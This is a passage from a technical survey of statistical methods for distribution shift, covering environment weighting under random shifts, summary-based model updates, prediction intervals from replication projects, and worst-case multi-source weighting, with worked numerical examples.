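4. Find the non-negative weights, adding up to 1, for which the weighted environment averages are closest to the test averages, by least squares.
5. Fit a predictor by minimising the sum of the environments' average training losses, each multiplied by its weight.

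Step 4 is a linear regression in which each row is a test function and each column is an environment. The invented example below has two environments and four test functions.

| Test function | A minus test | B minus test | 0.8 A + 0.2 B minus test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 2 | −0.10 | 0.20 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| 4 | −0.10 | −0.20 | −0.12 |
| Mean square | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.008 |

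Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 minimize the mean square. The combination fits worse than A alone on the first and last functions but better on the other two.

Jeong and Rothenhäusler prove that the usual regression tests remain valid here for large m, if the analyst allows negative weights. The analyst can use a t-test with L − K + 1 degrees of freedom to check whether an environment's best weight is zero, and an F-test to check whether all the environments should have equal weights. In the example, the 95 per cent confidence interval for A's weight runs from 0.07 to 1.53, so four test functions are too few to rule out equal weights. If the same pattern continued over 100 functions, the interval would narrow to between 0.72 and 0.88. The weights become more precise with more test functions in the same way that an ordinary regression becomes more precise with more people. An environment can resemble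 the test population and still get a weight near zero, because its errors may repeat those of a better environment.

The gaps that remain after the regression also measure how far off the outcomes are likely to be. For an average outcome, the approximate 95 per cent confidence interval is

weighted average ± 1.96 × (standard deviation of the outcome) × (root mean square of the remaining gaps)

In the example, the root mean square is √0.008, or about 0.09. For a death rate of around 10 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the interval extends about 5 percentage points in each direction. The theory behind the interval requires many test functions. Jeong and Rothenhäusler give a similar formula for the coefficients of a fitted model.

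To check the model, an analyst can plot the remaining gaps against the fitted values and compare their distribution with a normal one. One gap far larger than the rest suggests a systematic change in that covariate. But these plots can only reveal problems in the covariates. If the test hospital has adopted a treatment that halves deaths, every covariate average may still match perfectly, and the confidence interval will then be narrow but miss the true death rate.

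Under the model, any test functions with finite variance would work. In practice, Jeong and Rothenhäusler recommend choosing functions that matter for the problem, such as covariates related to the outcome. This is sensible because real shifts are unlikely to be equally strong in every direction, but it makes the weights depend on the analyst's judgement.

Economists use similar combinations, called synthetic controls, to estimate what would have happened in a state if it had not adopted a new policy. Some worst-case methods also approximate the test population by a weighted combination of environments. The random shift model explains why weights that match the covariates should also work for outcomes, and it gives an estimate of the error.

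### Weighting losses and averaging predictors

The regression needs only averages, but step 5 needs individual records from every environment. Hospitals that can share averages and fitted models, but not patient records, could instead use the same β as weights to average their models' predictions. For linear regression, the two approaches agree in some cases.

Let S_k be the matrix of second moments E_k[XXᵀ], where X includes a constant for the intercept, and let θ_k be the coefficients fitted in environment k. Minimising the weighted sum of squared errors gives

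θ = (Σ_k β_k S_k)⁻¹ Σ_k β_k S_k θ_k

If S_k is the same in every environment, it cancels, and θ = Σ_k β_k θ_k. The new model's predictions are then exactly the weighted average of the old models' predictions. If S_k differs, environments where the covariates vary more have more influence than their weights β_k alone would give them.

Suppose two environments have equal weights, and each model has one covariate and no intercept. If the second moments are 1 and 4 and the slopes are 1 and 2, weighting the losses gives a slope of 1.8, while averaging the models gives 1.5. If the second moments are 1 and 1.1 and the slopes are 1 and 1.2, weighting the losses gives 1.105 and averaging the models gives 1.1. The discrepancy depends on the product of the difference in second moments and the difference in slopes, so it is very small when both differences are small.

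The same holds for other smooth models. The expansion in Jeong and Rothenhäusler's proof implies that, under random shifts, the two approaches differ from each other by much less than either differs from the best predictor for the test population. If the second moments were exactly equal, the covariate means would be identical across environments and could not help to determine β.

The choice does matter for the large shifts in earlier examples, such as book and kitchen reviews, because a fixed average gives each model the same weight on every input.

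### Predicting income across US states

Jeong and Rothenhäusler tested the weights on census data by predicting the logarithm of a person's income. They started with a limited training set from California and added more and more data from Puerto Rico, whose economy, job market and living costs are very different. They used each of the other 49 states in turn as the test population.

The test functions were indicators for about 500 occupations, so the regression looked for the blend of California and Puerto Rico whose occupational mix was closest to that of the test state. All three methods under comparison used XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees:

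- Equal weighting gave every person in the training data the same weight.
- Importance weighting gave each person an estimated density ratio as a weight.
- The proposed method gave one weight to California and another to Puerto Rico.

For Texas, adding data from Puerto Rico at first lowered the error of all three methods. As the Puerto Rican share grew, the error rose again with equal and importance weighting, but stayed low with the proposed method even when most of the training data came from Puerto Rico. For Washington State, Puerto Rican data increased the error of equal and importance weighting from the start. The proposed method gave these data a weight close to zero and so avoided most of this increase. Results for the other states resembled one of these two patterns.

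Equal weighting fails here because it lets sample size determine each state's influence. For example, with 10,000 people from California and 30,000 from Puerto Rico, Puerto Rico would get 75 per cent of the weight, however little it resembled Texas, the test state. Importance weighting can favour Puerto Ricans whose recorded covariates look typical of Texas, but it assumes that they earn the same as similar Texans. The proposed method can reduce Puerto Rico's influence as a whole, although it doesn't correct for differences in earnings between similar people either.

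The study is a fairly easy test of the weights because it has only two training populations, one of them chosen as a poor match for most states. It shows that occupations contained enough information to limit the influence of an unsuitable environment. It is weaker evidence on whether the weights would be accurate when several states are plausible matches. The differences between California and Puerto Rico are also hard to describe as the sum of many small random changes, so the method's success doesn't confirm the random shift model.

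The regression also departed slightly from the theory because it compared raw occupational shares without scaling them to equal variance. Under random shifts, the squared gaps for an occupation with 1 per cent of the workforce are about ten times as large as those for one with 0.1 per cent, so common occupations had more influence on the weights.

### Gene expression across human tissues

The second application used GTEx, a collection of gene-expression measurements from 450 donors and 44 tissues. Jeong and Rothenhäusler treated each tissue as an environment. For each of 1,000 randomly chosen pairs of genes, the test function was the standardised product of the two expression levels, so its average within a tissue measures how strongly the two genes vary together.

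These data had motivated the random shift model. When Jeong and Rothenhäusler plotted the 1,000 averages for one tissue against those for another, some pairs of tissues showed a clear linear relation. A straight line explained 71 per cent of the variation for one pair and 2 per cent for another. The model predicts such lines because it treats each gene pair's gaps in the two tissues as drawn together from the same bivariate normal distribution, and Σ determines their correlation.

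They then took the brain's cortex as the test population and regressed its averages on those of four other tissues:

| Training tissue | Weight | Standard error | p-value for zero weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal cortex | 0.785 | 0.018 | < 0.001 |
| Cerebellum | 0.169 | 0.022 | < 0.001 |
| Visceral fat | 0.046 | 0.025 | 0.066 |
| Subcutaneous fat | −0.0001 | 0.030 | 0.997 |

The ordering makes anatomical sense because the frontal cortex is part of the cortex. The F-test clearly rejected equal weights (F = 344). The estimated weights removed 51 per cent of the total squared gap left by equal weights, which lowered the typical gap from about 0.20 to 0.14 standard deviations. The test functions were nearly uncorrelated, and the diagnostic plots showed no clear departure from the model.

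Part of the remaining gap is sampling error, which the theory treats as negligible. With at most 450 donors per tissue, the average of a test function has a standard error of at least 0.05 standard deviations. This error doesn't necessarily distort the weights much, because it affects covariate and outcome averages in the same way. But sampling error in the test covariates widens the confidence intervals.

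The study shows that one set of weights can describe many features of a tissue at once, and that the gaps look random. It had no separate outcome to predict, so it did not test whether these weights would also predict an unmeasured property of the cortex.

### Systematic and random shifts together

Some differences between populations are not random. For example, a hospital that specialises in older patients will have more of them every year. *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (Jin and Rothenhäusler, 2026) therefore combines two kinds of shift. A few covariates, such as age, first undergo a systematic covariate shift, and then a random shift changes covariates and outcomes together. The method estimates the average outcome in a test population from a single training population.

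If the shift is purely random, the estimate combines three averages. Let Q(x) be a model of the expected outcome fitted to the training population:

estimate = E_k[Y − Q(X)] + α E_k[Q(X)] + (1 − α) E_T[Q(X)]

The first term corrects for errors in the model. The other two average its predictions over the training and the test covariates. Only the latter reflect the actual mix of test patients, but that average is noisy when there are few of them. Write δ² for the strength of the random shift, which was s_kk / m above, and n_k and n_T for the numbers of training and test patients. The best value of α is

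α = (1/n_T) / (1/n_k + δ² + 1/n_T)

With 1,000 training patients, 100 test patients and no shift, α is 0.91, so the estimate relies mainly on the training sample. With δ² = 0.009, the training average is as uncertain as the test average and α is 0.5. With δ² = 0.09, α is about 0.1.

Jin and Rothenhäusler prove that under a purely random shift, the variance of this estimate is no larger than that of one that reweights individual training patients to balance the covariates exactly. They prove this for a case that favours balancing, where the balanced covariates determine the outcome apart from independent noise. Individual weights partly reproduce the random fluctuations in the covariates, which makes the estimate noisier without correcting for the random changes in the outcomes.

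For the hybrid model, the analyst applies importance weights only to the covariates that changed systematically, identified by gaps too large for a random shift. The analyst then uses the remaining covariates to estimate δ² as the value at which their squared gaps, divided by their expected size, average 1. The selection step has no formal guarantee yet, although different selection rules led to similar results.

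Jin and Rothenhäusler compared their estimates with those of two standard methods that assume only covariate shift. On data from two groups of experiments run at many sites, their estimates were generally more accurate, with an error up to 40 per cent lower for one hypothesis. They also used data from one US state at a time to estimate the share of people in another state who earn more than $50,000. Their errors were again lower, especially for Missouri, North Carolina and Tennessee.

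The confidence intervals were less successful on the income data. They covered the true share more often than those of the standard methods, but still not often enough for states such as California, New York and Tennessee. Jin and Rothenhäusler point to the assumption that the same δ² applies to both covariates and outcomes, and suggest that incomes may differ more between states than the covariates do. A possible remedy is to check how the conclusions change with a larger δ² for the outcome, but one can't tell from the covariates how much larger it should be.

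### Updating one model from subgroup summaries

Sometimes the only information about the test population is a published table of averages by subgroup. *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift* (Zhang and Rothenhäusler, 2026) proposes SAGE (Summary Adapted Gradient Estimator), which uses such a table to adjust a model trained on one other population. The table normally includes average outcomes as well as average covariates, so the problem is easier than predicting for an unlabelled population.

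SAGE works as follows:

1. Fit a model with coefficients θ_0 to the training data. At θ_0, the gradient of the loss, meaning its rate of change with each coefficient, averages zero over the training records.
2. Use a linear regression on the training data to approximate each record's gradient from its subgroup, covariates and outcome.
3. Apply the regression coefficients to the differences between the test and training summaries. The result, g, estimates the average gradient in the test population.
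4. Update the coefficients to θ_0 − γH⁻¹g, where H is the average matrix of second derivatives of the loss in the training data.

With γ = 1, this is a full Newton step, a standard move towards the minimum of a function. But the summaries may come from few people, in which case a full step would adapt the model to noise. Under the random shift model, the best step size is

γ = (1/n_k + δ²) / (1/n_k + δ² + 1/n_T)

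where n_T is the number of people behind the summaries. This equals 1 − α from the formula above, and the analyst again estimates δ² from the size of the gaps. Zhang and Rothenhäusler also show that entropy balancing, which reweights the training records until their averages match the summaries, is equivalent to a full step in large samples.

One test was to predict people's blood lead levels using US health surveys at least ten years apart. The training data were 1,000 records from one survey year, and the summaries gave averages by race for another year. The table shows the mean squared error over 15 pairs of years. The last row uses the step size with the lowest error on the test data, which an analyst would not know.

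| Method | Summaries from 800 people | Summaries from 10 people |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| Step size that ignores the shift (δ² = 0) | 0.083 | 0.106 |
| Entropy balancing | 0.087 | 0.095 |
| Full step | 0.074 | 0.088 |
| SAGE | 0.074 | 0.085 |
| Best step size in hindsight | 0.074 | 0.078 |

When the summaries come from only 10 people, ignoring the shift gives a step size of 0.01, which hardly changes the model. SAGE takes a larger step because the gaps between the surveys are larger than sampling error would explain. On average, SAGE does only slightly better than a full step, but for some pairs of years the full step did worse than the original model. SAGE improved predictions even for several of the longest intervals between surveys, where the random shift model fitted poorly because the gaps did not follow a normal distribution.

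In a second test, Zhang and Rothenhäusler predicted daily sales of 50 items at nine shops with a model trained on a tenth shop. SAGE improved predictions for all nine and did better than entropy balancing for six. They also adapted the method to neural networks by updating only the final layer. Updating a network trained on Medicare payments to Californian hospitals reduced its errors by 26 to 39 per cent in Michigan, Minnesota and Wisconsin. The update made almost no difference in Indiana and Missouri, where a full step increased the error.

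## Whether similar covariates imply similar outcomes

Under the random shift model, differences in average covariates between populations indicate the size of the unobserved difference in their average outcomes. Testing this assumption requires outcome data from many populations. Replication projects in the social sciences provide such data, because dozens of laboratories run the same experiment on their own participants. Jin and colleagues used two of these projects, which together contain 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites.

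### Predicting one replication from another

In the Pipeline project, 25 laboratories tested hypotheses about moral judgement on 29 populations. The project's leader invited laboratories with access to people who, theory predicted, would show the original effect. The 36 sites in Many Labs 1 volunteered and did not have to meet such a condition. They repeated studies of classic and newer effects, such as the effect of describing the same choice as a gain or a loss. The laboratories in each project followed a common procedure as closely as they could. The covariates include each participant's political ideology, gender, age, education and income.

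Most of the studies are randomised experiments, so the target is the average treatment effect, which is the difference in average outcome between people who receive a treatment and people who don't. For each hypothesis and each ordered pair of sites, Jin and colleagues predicted the second site's effect using all the data from the first site but only the covariates from the second. They then compared the prediction with the effect that the second site's laboratory had measured.

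The measured effect contains sampling error, so even a perfect method would not predict it exactly. Jin and colleagues therefore judged each method by the coverage of its prediction intervals. If a method's assumptions hold, its 95 per cent intervals should contain the second site's estimate for about 95 per cent of pairs. Lower coverage means the populations differ in ways the method ignores.

### How little the covariates explain

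Intervals that assumed identical populations fell short of 95 per cent coverage in both projects, so the sites differed despite the common procedure. Jin and colleagues adjusted for the covariates in two standard ways, entropy balancing and a doubly robust estimator, which combines weights with a model of the outcome. The adjusted intervals also fell short. Their coverage was sometimes even lower than without adjustment, because they understated the remaining uncertainty. The adjusted estimates were not reliably closer to the second site's result.

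Jin and colleagues call this the explanatory role of covariate shift. Covariates explain a difference between two sites if adjusting for them removes it.

In *Is it who you are or where you are?*, Lu, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2021) estimated how much covariates explain differences between sites. They reanalysed three sets of experiments on American welfare-to-work programmes, with 69,399 participants at 59 sites in seven states. Each site randomly assigned people either to attend a job-training programme or to be barred from it. The outcome was whether a person had a job two years later, and the 23 covariates included earlier earnings, number of children and completion of high school.

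Lu and colleagues reweighted the participants at each site to resemble the pooled population. The standard deviation of the programmes' effects across sites, after allowing for sampling error, fell only from 6.0 to 5.7 percentage points. If the effects had differed only because different people took part, reweighting would have made them alike. The covariates therefore explained 1 − (5.7/6.0)², or just under 10 per cent, of the variance in effects.

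That figure is imprecise. The weights removed 80 per cent of the covariate imbalance but reduced the median effective sample size from 729 to 181. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the second standard deviation is 3.6 to 8.3 points. If the first standard deviation is right, 3.6 would mean that the covariates explained 64 per cent of the variance, and 8.3 would mean that they had been masking differences between sites.

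The adjustment also changed the ranking of the three sets of experiments. Project Independence seemed the least effective before reweighting but not afterwards, though its adjusted effect was very uncertain. Every site in that project had a larger share of new welfare applicants than any site in the other two sets. So covariates can matter for one large, systematic difference even when they explain little of the overall variation.

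### Measuring both shifts on a common scale

Covariate shift may also indicate how large the conditional shift is likely to be. A site with unusual participants may have unusual outcomes too, for reasons that nobody recorded. Jin and colleagues call this the predictive role of covariate shift, and they tested it by comparing the sizes of the two shifts.

Let A be 1 for participants who receive the treatment and 0 for the others, and let π be the probability of treatment. The average of

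φ = AY/π − (1 − A)Y/(1 − π)

is then the treatment effect. Write φ_k(x) for the expected value of φ at the training site k for people with covariates x. The difference between the effects at the two sites has two parts:

E_T[φ] − E_k[φ] = {E_T[φ_k(X)] − E_k[φ_k(X)]} + E_T[φ − φ_k(X)]

Reweighting corrects the part in curly brackets, which comes from covariate shift. The last term comes from conditional shift, and computing it requires outcomes from the test site. Jin and colleagues standardise this term by dividing it by its standard deviation at the training site:

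c = E_T[φ − φ_k(X)] / sd_k(φ − φ_k(X))

Dividing the covariate part by the standard deviation of φ_k(X) would be the obvious counterpart, but that standard deviation is close to zero when the covariates hardly predict the effect, which makes the ratio unstable. They instead use the typical gap in the covariates themselves. For L uncorrelated covariates,

t = √[(1/L) Σ_l (E_T[X_l] − E_k[X_l])² / Var_k(X_l)]

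A value of 0.3 means that covariate averages typically differ by 0.3 standard deviations.

The relative size of covariate shift and conditional shift depends heavily on the scale used to measure them. Suppose that age is the only covariate, the effect of a treatment increases by 0.05 for each standard deviation of age, and the average ages at two sites differ by 0.4 standard deviations. Covariate shift then changes the effect by 0.02. If c is 0.1 and the standard deviation of φ − φ_k(X) is 2, conditional shift changes it by 0.20. Conditional shift therefore accounts for 91 per cent of the difference between the sites, even though it is only a quarter as large as covariate shift on the standardised scale.

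In both projects, the size of c was below t for most pairs of sites, and the two tended to rise together. For example, pairs with one American and one foreign site usually had larger shifts of both kinds than pairs within the United States. When Jin and colleagues tried measures without the standardisation or the more stable version of t, the pattern either disappeared or led to much wider intervals.

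The welfare-to-work sites seem to fit the same pattern. If half the participants attended a programme and about half found work, φ has a standard deviation of roughly 1 once outcomes are measured from their average. The 5.7 points of unexplained variation then correspond to a c of about 0.06. In most sites, the covariates differed from the pooled population's by more than 0.15 standard deviations before weighting. By this rough calculation, covariates can explain less than 10 per cent of the variance and still shift by more than the outcomes do.

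### Why covariates might shift more than effects

Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with a version of the random shift model in which participants' recorded and unrecorded characteristics both change at random. The probability of treatment does not change, because the laboratories fix it. Much of the variation in φ comes from the random assignment to treatment, and this part can't shift between sites.

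Let R be the share of the variance of φ − φ_k(X) that comes from participants' characteristics, and let δ² again be the strength of the random shift. With n_k and n_T participants at the two sites, the expected squares of the two measures are approximately

conditional: 1/n_k + 1/n_T + Rδ²
covariate: 1/n_k + 1/n_T + δ²

Since R is at most 1, the conditional shift is typically no larger than the covariate shift. How often c is smaller than t depends on the sample sizes, δ² and R. Suppose that each site has 100 participants, δ² is 0.1 and R is 0.06, roughly its value if individual effects had a standard deviation of 0.5 and φ had a standard deviation of 2. The expected squares of c and t are then 0.026 and 0.12. With many covariates, c/t is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 0.47, so c is smaller than t in about 97 per cent of pairs.

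If the two populations were identical, both measures would reflect only sampling error, and c would be smaller than t in about 68 per cent of pairs. The model therefore doesn't guarantee that t is an upper limit, but t works as one when covariates shift by clearly more than sampling error and the treatment affects most people similarly.

This matters for predicting outcomes, such as deaths in a new hospital, because there is no randomised treatment to hold part of the variation fixed. If the outcome depends entirely on patients' recorded and unrecorded characteristics, R is 1, so the two shifts have the same typical size and the conditional shift exceeds t about a third of the time. Some Pipeline studies measured an average outcome, but most of the evidence concerns treatment effects, for which the model predicts a more favourable ratio.

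### Turning covariate gaps into prediction intervals

If the ratio c/t usually lies between two limits r_L and r_U, an analyst can predict the effect at the test site with the interval

from θ_w + r_L t s to θ_w + r_U t s

Here θ_w is the estimate after adjusting for the covariates, and s is the estimated standard deviation of φ − φ_k(X). The analyst can compute all three of θ_w, t and s without outcomes from the test site. Jin and colleagues set the limits in two ways:

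- The constant version uses −1 and 1, which amounts to assuming that conditional shift is no larger than covariate shift.
- The calibrated version uses the middle 95 per cent of the ratios found for other hypotheses at the same sites.

For an adjusted effect of 0.30, with t = 0.3 and s = 2, the constant version gives an interval from −0.30 to 0.90. If the ratios for other hypotheses mostly lay between −0.8 and 0.8, the calibrated interval would run from −0.18 to 0.78. Both intervals include zero, so a conditional shift well within the limits could cancel the whole effect.

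The covariate gap changes the interval's width but doesn't shift its centre any further than the usual adjustment does. The gap indicates how far off the estimate may be, but not in which direction, so it can't be used to correct the estimate.

With constant limits, the intervals reached the intended 95 per cent coverage in most cases. Calibrated intervals came close to 95 per cent in both projects and were nearly as short as intervals based on the true size of the shifts, which an analyst would not know. However, calibration requires outcomes from the same sites for other questions, so a hospital with no recorded outcomes could not use it. A hospital that had recorded deaths but not readmissions could use the deaths to calibrate its intervals for readmissions.

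Jin and colleagues also computed worst-case intervals, which allow any conditional shift up to a maximum KL divergence. They set the maximum using the actual differences between the sites, which would not be known in practice. These intervals also reached 95 per cent coverage but were much wider.

A possible reason is that, under the random shift model, random changes of variance v in m cells typically move the average of a function by only √(v/m) standard deviations, because they partly cancel out. If the same amount of change instead raised the probability of exactly those cells where the function is high, it could move the average by as much as √v standard deviations, which is ten times the typical movement when there are 100 cells.

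### Populations that differ by design

Jin and colleagues limit their conclusions to settings like these projects, where researchers try to run the same study everywhere and deviations are unintended. They exclude, for example, cases where one site deliberately recruits students while another recruits only middle-aged people, or where researchers change the experimental materials from site to site.

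Recruitment quotas are an extreme example. If every laboratory recruits the same mix of ages, sexes and levels of education, t is close to zero and the intervals shrink to almost nothing, however much the participants differ in unrecorded ways. The researchers made the covariates match, so the match is no evidence that the participants are similar in other ways. In Zuo and Wang's example, two different shifts have the same effect on the covariates, which shows that the problem can also arise without deliberate selection.

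Jin and colleagues repeated their analysis on 13 panels of online and offline participants that another team had chosen because it expected them to differ. Adjusting for covariates again failed to explain the differences between panels across four hypotheses. The conditional shift was below t for most pairs of panels, often by a wide margin, so the constant intervals had valid coverage but were much longer than necessary. Calibrating the limits on some of the panels made the intervals for the others much shorter.

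Jin and colleagues suggest that the team's choices diversified the recorded characteristics more than the unrecorded ones, while unintended changes affected both equally. The appropriate ratio between covariate and conditional shift therefore depends on how the populations were formed. Covariate gaps overstate the conditional shift between panels chosen for demographic variety and understate it between samples with the same quotas.

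### Loss of accuracy on census and traffic data

The evidence from prediction models is less encouraging. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues trained models on census and traffic records from one place or period and tested them on records from another. One task was to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000.

To separate the two shifts, they used a method that compares the populations on inputs that are common in both. It weights the inputs in proportion to

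P_k(x) P_T(x) / [P_k(x) + P_T(x)]

which is small wherever either population has few cases. With the inputs held fixed in this way, any loss of accuracy on moving from the training outcomes to the test outcomes must come from conditional shift. The method attributes the rest of the loss to covariate shift.

Liu and colleagues examined 169 pairs of populations in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. In 87.2 per cent of these pairs, conditional shift accounted for more than half of the drop. The table shows seven examples, including a milder one. The last column gives the R² between accuracy in the training and test populations, across 22 algorithms with 200 settings each.

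| Task | Training and test populations | Loss of accuracy (points) | Share due to conditional shift (%) | R² of the accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California, Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89 | 0.19 |
| Change of address | Mississippi, Hawaii | 8.3 | 82 | 0.37 |
| Taxi trips | New York, Bogotá | 16.1 | 100 | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska, Louisiana | 16.5 | 62 | 0.38 |
| Traffic accidents | California, Oregon | 21.6 | 60 | 0.04 |
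| Public health insurance | 2010, 2017 | 6.4 | 13 | 0.75 |
| Income | Mostly younger, mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0 | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues created the last example by resampling people from one state to change the mix of ages. Where covariate shift dominated, models that did well in the training population also tended to do well in the test population. For traffic accidents, a model's accuracy in California barely predicted its accuracy in Oregon.

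They suspect that missing covariates cause most of the conditional shift. For instance, local economic and political conditions affect incomes but are not in a person's census record. Images and texts usually contain most of the information needed to label them, which may be why it was reasonable to assume shared outcomes for handwritten digits and product reviews. To supply some of the missing context, *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) converts each record into features with a language model and can add written information about the place.

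These results conflict less with the replication projects than they may seem to. The figure of 87.2 per cent describes pairs with a large loss of accuracy rather than typical pairs. It also concerns the explanatory role, because it measures how much of the loss would remain if the covariates matched. Conditional shift can account for nearly all of a difference even when it is the smaller shift on the standardised scale, as the example with age showed. Liu and colleagues did not test whether populations with larger covariate gaps also had larger conditional shifts.

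Conditional shift caused 89 per cent of the loss of accuracy between California and Puerto Rico, so reweighting Californians to look like Puerto Ricans would have corrected little of it. But the covariates did indicate that incomes might differ. Jeong and Rothenhäusler's regression compared only the mix of occupations, and it gave almost no weight to Puerto Rico, which was a poor source of training data for Washington State.

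The size of the difference is harder to predict from census data. Liu and colleagues found that the relation between covariates and income differed most between California and Puerto Rico for college-educated people in management, business and education. This looks like a systematic difference in particular labour markets, not the sum of many small random changes, and it need not be about as large as the gaps in the covariates.

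Observing a few outcomes from the test population can help determine whether similar covariates imply similar outcomes. Liu and colleagues report that even a small labelled sample helps considerably, and they suggest collecting it where the relation between covariates and outcomes seems to differ most.

### Choosing between environments by similarity

Even if environments with larger covariate shifts tend to have larger conditional shifts, this does not guarantee that ranking them by covariate shift also ranks them by conditional shift. Suppose each environment's conditional shift is normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation proportional to its covariate gap t, and the shifts are independent. If one environment's gap is r times as large as another's, the environment with the smaller gap has the smaller conditional shift in magnitude with probability (2/π) arctan(r), where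 π is the usual constant.

| Covariate gap of the farther environment, relative to the closer one | Probability that the closer one has the smaller conditional shift (%) |
|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 56 |
| 2 times | 70 |
| 5 times | 87 |

If one environment's covariates are only slightly more similar to the target population's than another's, its outcomes are therefore only slightly more likely than not to be more similar too. Spreading the weight across environments is safer than picking the closest one. With a gap ratio of 1.2, the best weights are 0.59 and 0.41, which reduce the expected squared conditional shift by 41 per cent compared with using the closer environment alone.

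That reduction depends on the shifts being independent. If two training states lack an income subsidy that the test state has introduced, their models will be wrong in the same direction. Averaging the models won't remove this error, and it may not be detectable from the covariates.

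## Choosing weights for the worst case

When similar covariates are only weak evidence of similar outcomes, an analyst may prefer to choose the predictor that performs best in the worst case rather than guess which environment the test population resembles. Wang, Bühlmann and Guo (2023) developed this approach for environments whose conditional distributions differ, in *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*.

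### Maximising the smallest gain

Wang and colleagues assume that the test population's conditional distribution is a mixture of those in the environments:

P_T(y | x) = Σ_k q_k P_k(y | x)

The shares q_k are unknown, non-negative and add up to 1. They are the same for every input, whereas a joint mixture's shares change with the input. In the two-hospital example, no constant shares produce the joint mixture's risks of 0.14 and 0.56, because A's share would have to be 0.8 for younger patients and 0.2 for older ones.

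The measure of performance is the gain

R(f) = E_T[Y² − (Y − f(X))²]

which is the reduction in squared error compared with predicting zero for everyone. If the outcome has a mean of zero, the gain is the variance that f explains. Wang and colleagues look for the predictor whose smallest gain, over all possible shares, is as large as possible.

Write f_k(x) for the expected outcome in environment k and f_q for the blend Σ_k q_k f_k. Expanding the square gives

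R(f) = E_T[2 f_q(X) f(X) − f(X)²]

For given shares q, the best predictor is f_q itself, and its gain is E_T[f_q(X)²]. Since R is linear in q and concave in f, a minimax theorem allows the analyst to solve the problem in reverse order: first find the shares for which the best possible gain is smallest, then use the best predictor for those shares. The solution is

f* = Σ_k q*_k f_k, where q* minimises qᵀΓq and Γ_kl = E_T[f_k(X) f_l(X)]

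The worst-case predictor is therefore a weighted average of the per-environment predictors, with one weight per environment. Finding the weights means solving a convex quadratic program, which standard software does quickly.

Geometrically, f* is the blend closest to zero. Its gain is at least q*ᵀΓq* for every mixture, so f* never does worse than predicting zero if the mixture assumption holds. f* keeps the effects that the environments agree on, while effects with opposite signs cancel. For example, if two environments have the predictors 2x_1 + x_2 and 2x_1 − x_2, and the covariates are uncorrelated with mean 0 and variance 1, then the weights are equal and f* is 2x_1. If the environments agree on the sign of an effect but not its size, f* uses the smaller effect. With predictors x_1 and 3x_1, for instance, x_1 gets all the weight.

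### How the baseline determines the weights

In the two-hospital example, A's model predicts risks of 0.10 for younger patients and 0.40 for older ones, B's predicts 0.30 and 0.60, and half of the test patients are older. This gives

Γ_AA = 0.5 × 0.10² + 0.5 × 0.40² = 0.085
Γ_AB = 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.135
Γ_BB = 0.5 × 0.30² + 0.5 × 0.60² = 0.225

Without the constraint that weights lie between 0 and 1, the best weight on A would be (Γ_BB − Γ_AB) / (Γ_AA + Γ_BB − 2Γ_AB) = 0.09 / 0.04 = 2.25. This is above the maximum of 1, so A gets all the weight. The formula has the same form as the one for random-shift weights, but Γ contains the sizes of the predictions instead of the environments' distances from the test population.

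The method chooses A's model because its predictions are closer to zero. If the test outcomes follow A's risks, A's model gains 0.085 over predicting zero, and an equal blend gains 0.075. If they follow B's risks, the gains are 0.185 and 0.215. Both predictors have their smallest gain under A's risks, because predicting zero is already fairly accurate when risks are low. The method therefore favours the predictor that does better under A's risks, although nothing suggests that the test hospital is more like A.

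Predicting that nobody will die is an odd standard of comparison. Wang and colleagues prove the same result for any fixed baseline h(x). Γ is then computed from f_k − h instead of f_k, and f* is the blend closest to h. Suppose the baseline is a risk of 0.35 for everyone, the average of the four predictions. Relative to this baseline, A's predictions are −0.25 and 0.05, and B's are −0.05 and 0.25. Γ_AA and Γ_BB are both 0.0325, so the weights are equal.

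| Baseline risk | Weight on A | Prediction for younger patients | Prediction for older patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The last row shows what an analyst would get from the same data as in the first row by recording survival instead of death as the outcome and leaving the baseline at zero. All the weight moves from A to B.

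The two models differ by 0.20 for every patient, so choosing the weights amounts to choosing an overall death rate for the test hospital. That rate can't be inferred from the patients' ages, so the baseline determines the weights. An analyst should therefore have a reason for the choice of baseline, such as a known regional death rate. If the baseline is itself a blend of the environments' predictors, the method simply returns it, because it is the closest blend to itself.

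Other worst-case criteria give different weights. Minimising the largest squared error favours the environment with the noisiest outcomes. In the example, the outcome's variance within an age group averages 0.165 under A's risks and 0.225 under B's, and this criterion puts all the weight on B. Minimising the largest regret, the extra error compared with the best predictor for the same mixture, requires no baseline. It selects the centre of the smallest ball that contains all the predictors, so when there are only two environments, they always get equal weights.

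Wang and colleagues prefer the gain to squared error because the gain does not depend on noise, and to regret because minimising regret is NP-hard when the analyst restricts the shares to a general convex set. With no restriction, however, minimising regret is also a simple quadratic program, and regret has the advantage of not depending on a baseline.

### What the test covariates do

The test covariates affect the weights only through Γ, which averages products of predictions over the test inputs. They determine the inputs at which the method compares the predictors, but they don't indicate which environment is closest to the test population.

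The weights can move away from the environment that is more similar to the test population. If 20 per cent of the test patients are older, as at hospital A, and the baseline is still 0.35, A's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.05. This happens because most patients are now younger, and B's prediction for them, 0.30, is closer to the baseline than A's, 0.10. If 80 per cent of the patients are older, as at hospital B, A's weight rises to 0.95. Resetting the baseline to the average of the two models' mean predictions for the new patients gives equal weights for any age mix.

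### Correcting the estimated weights

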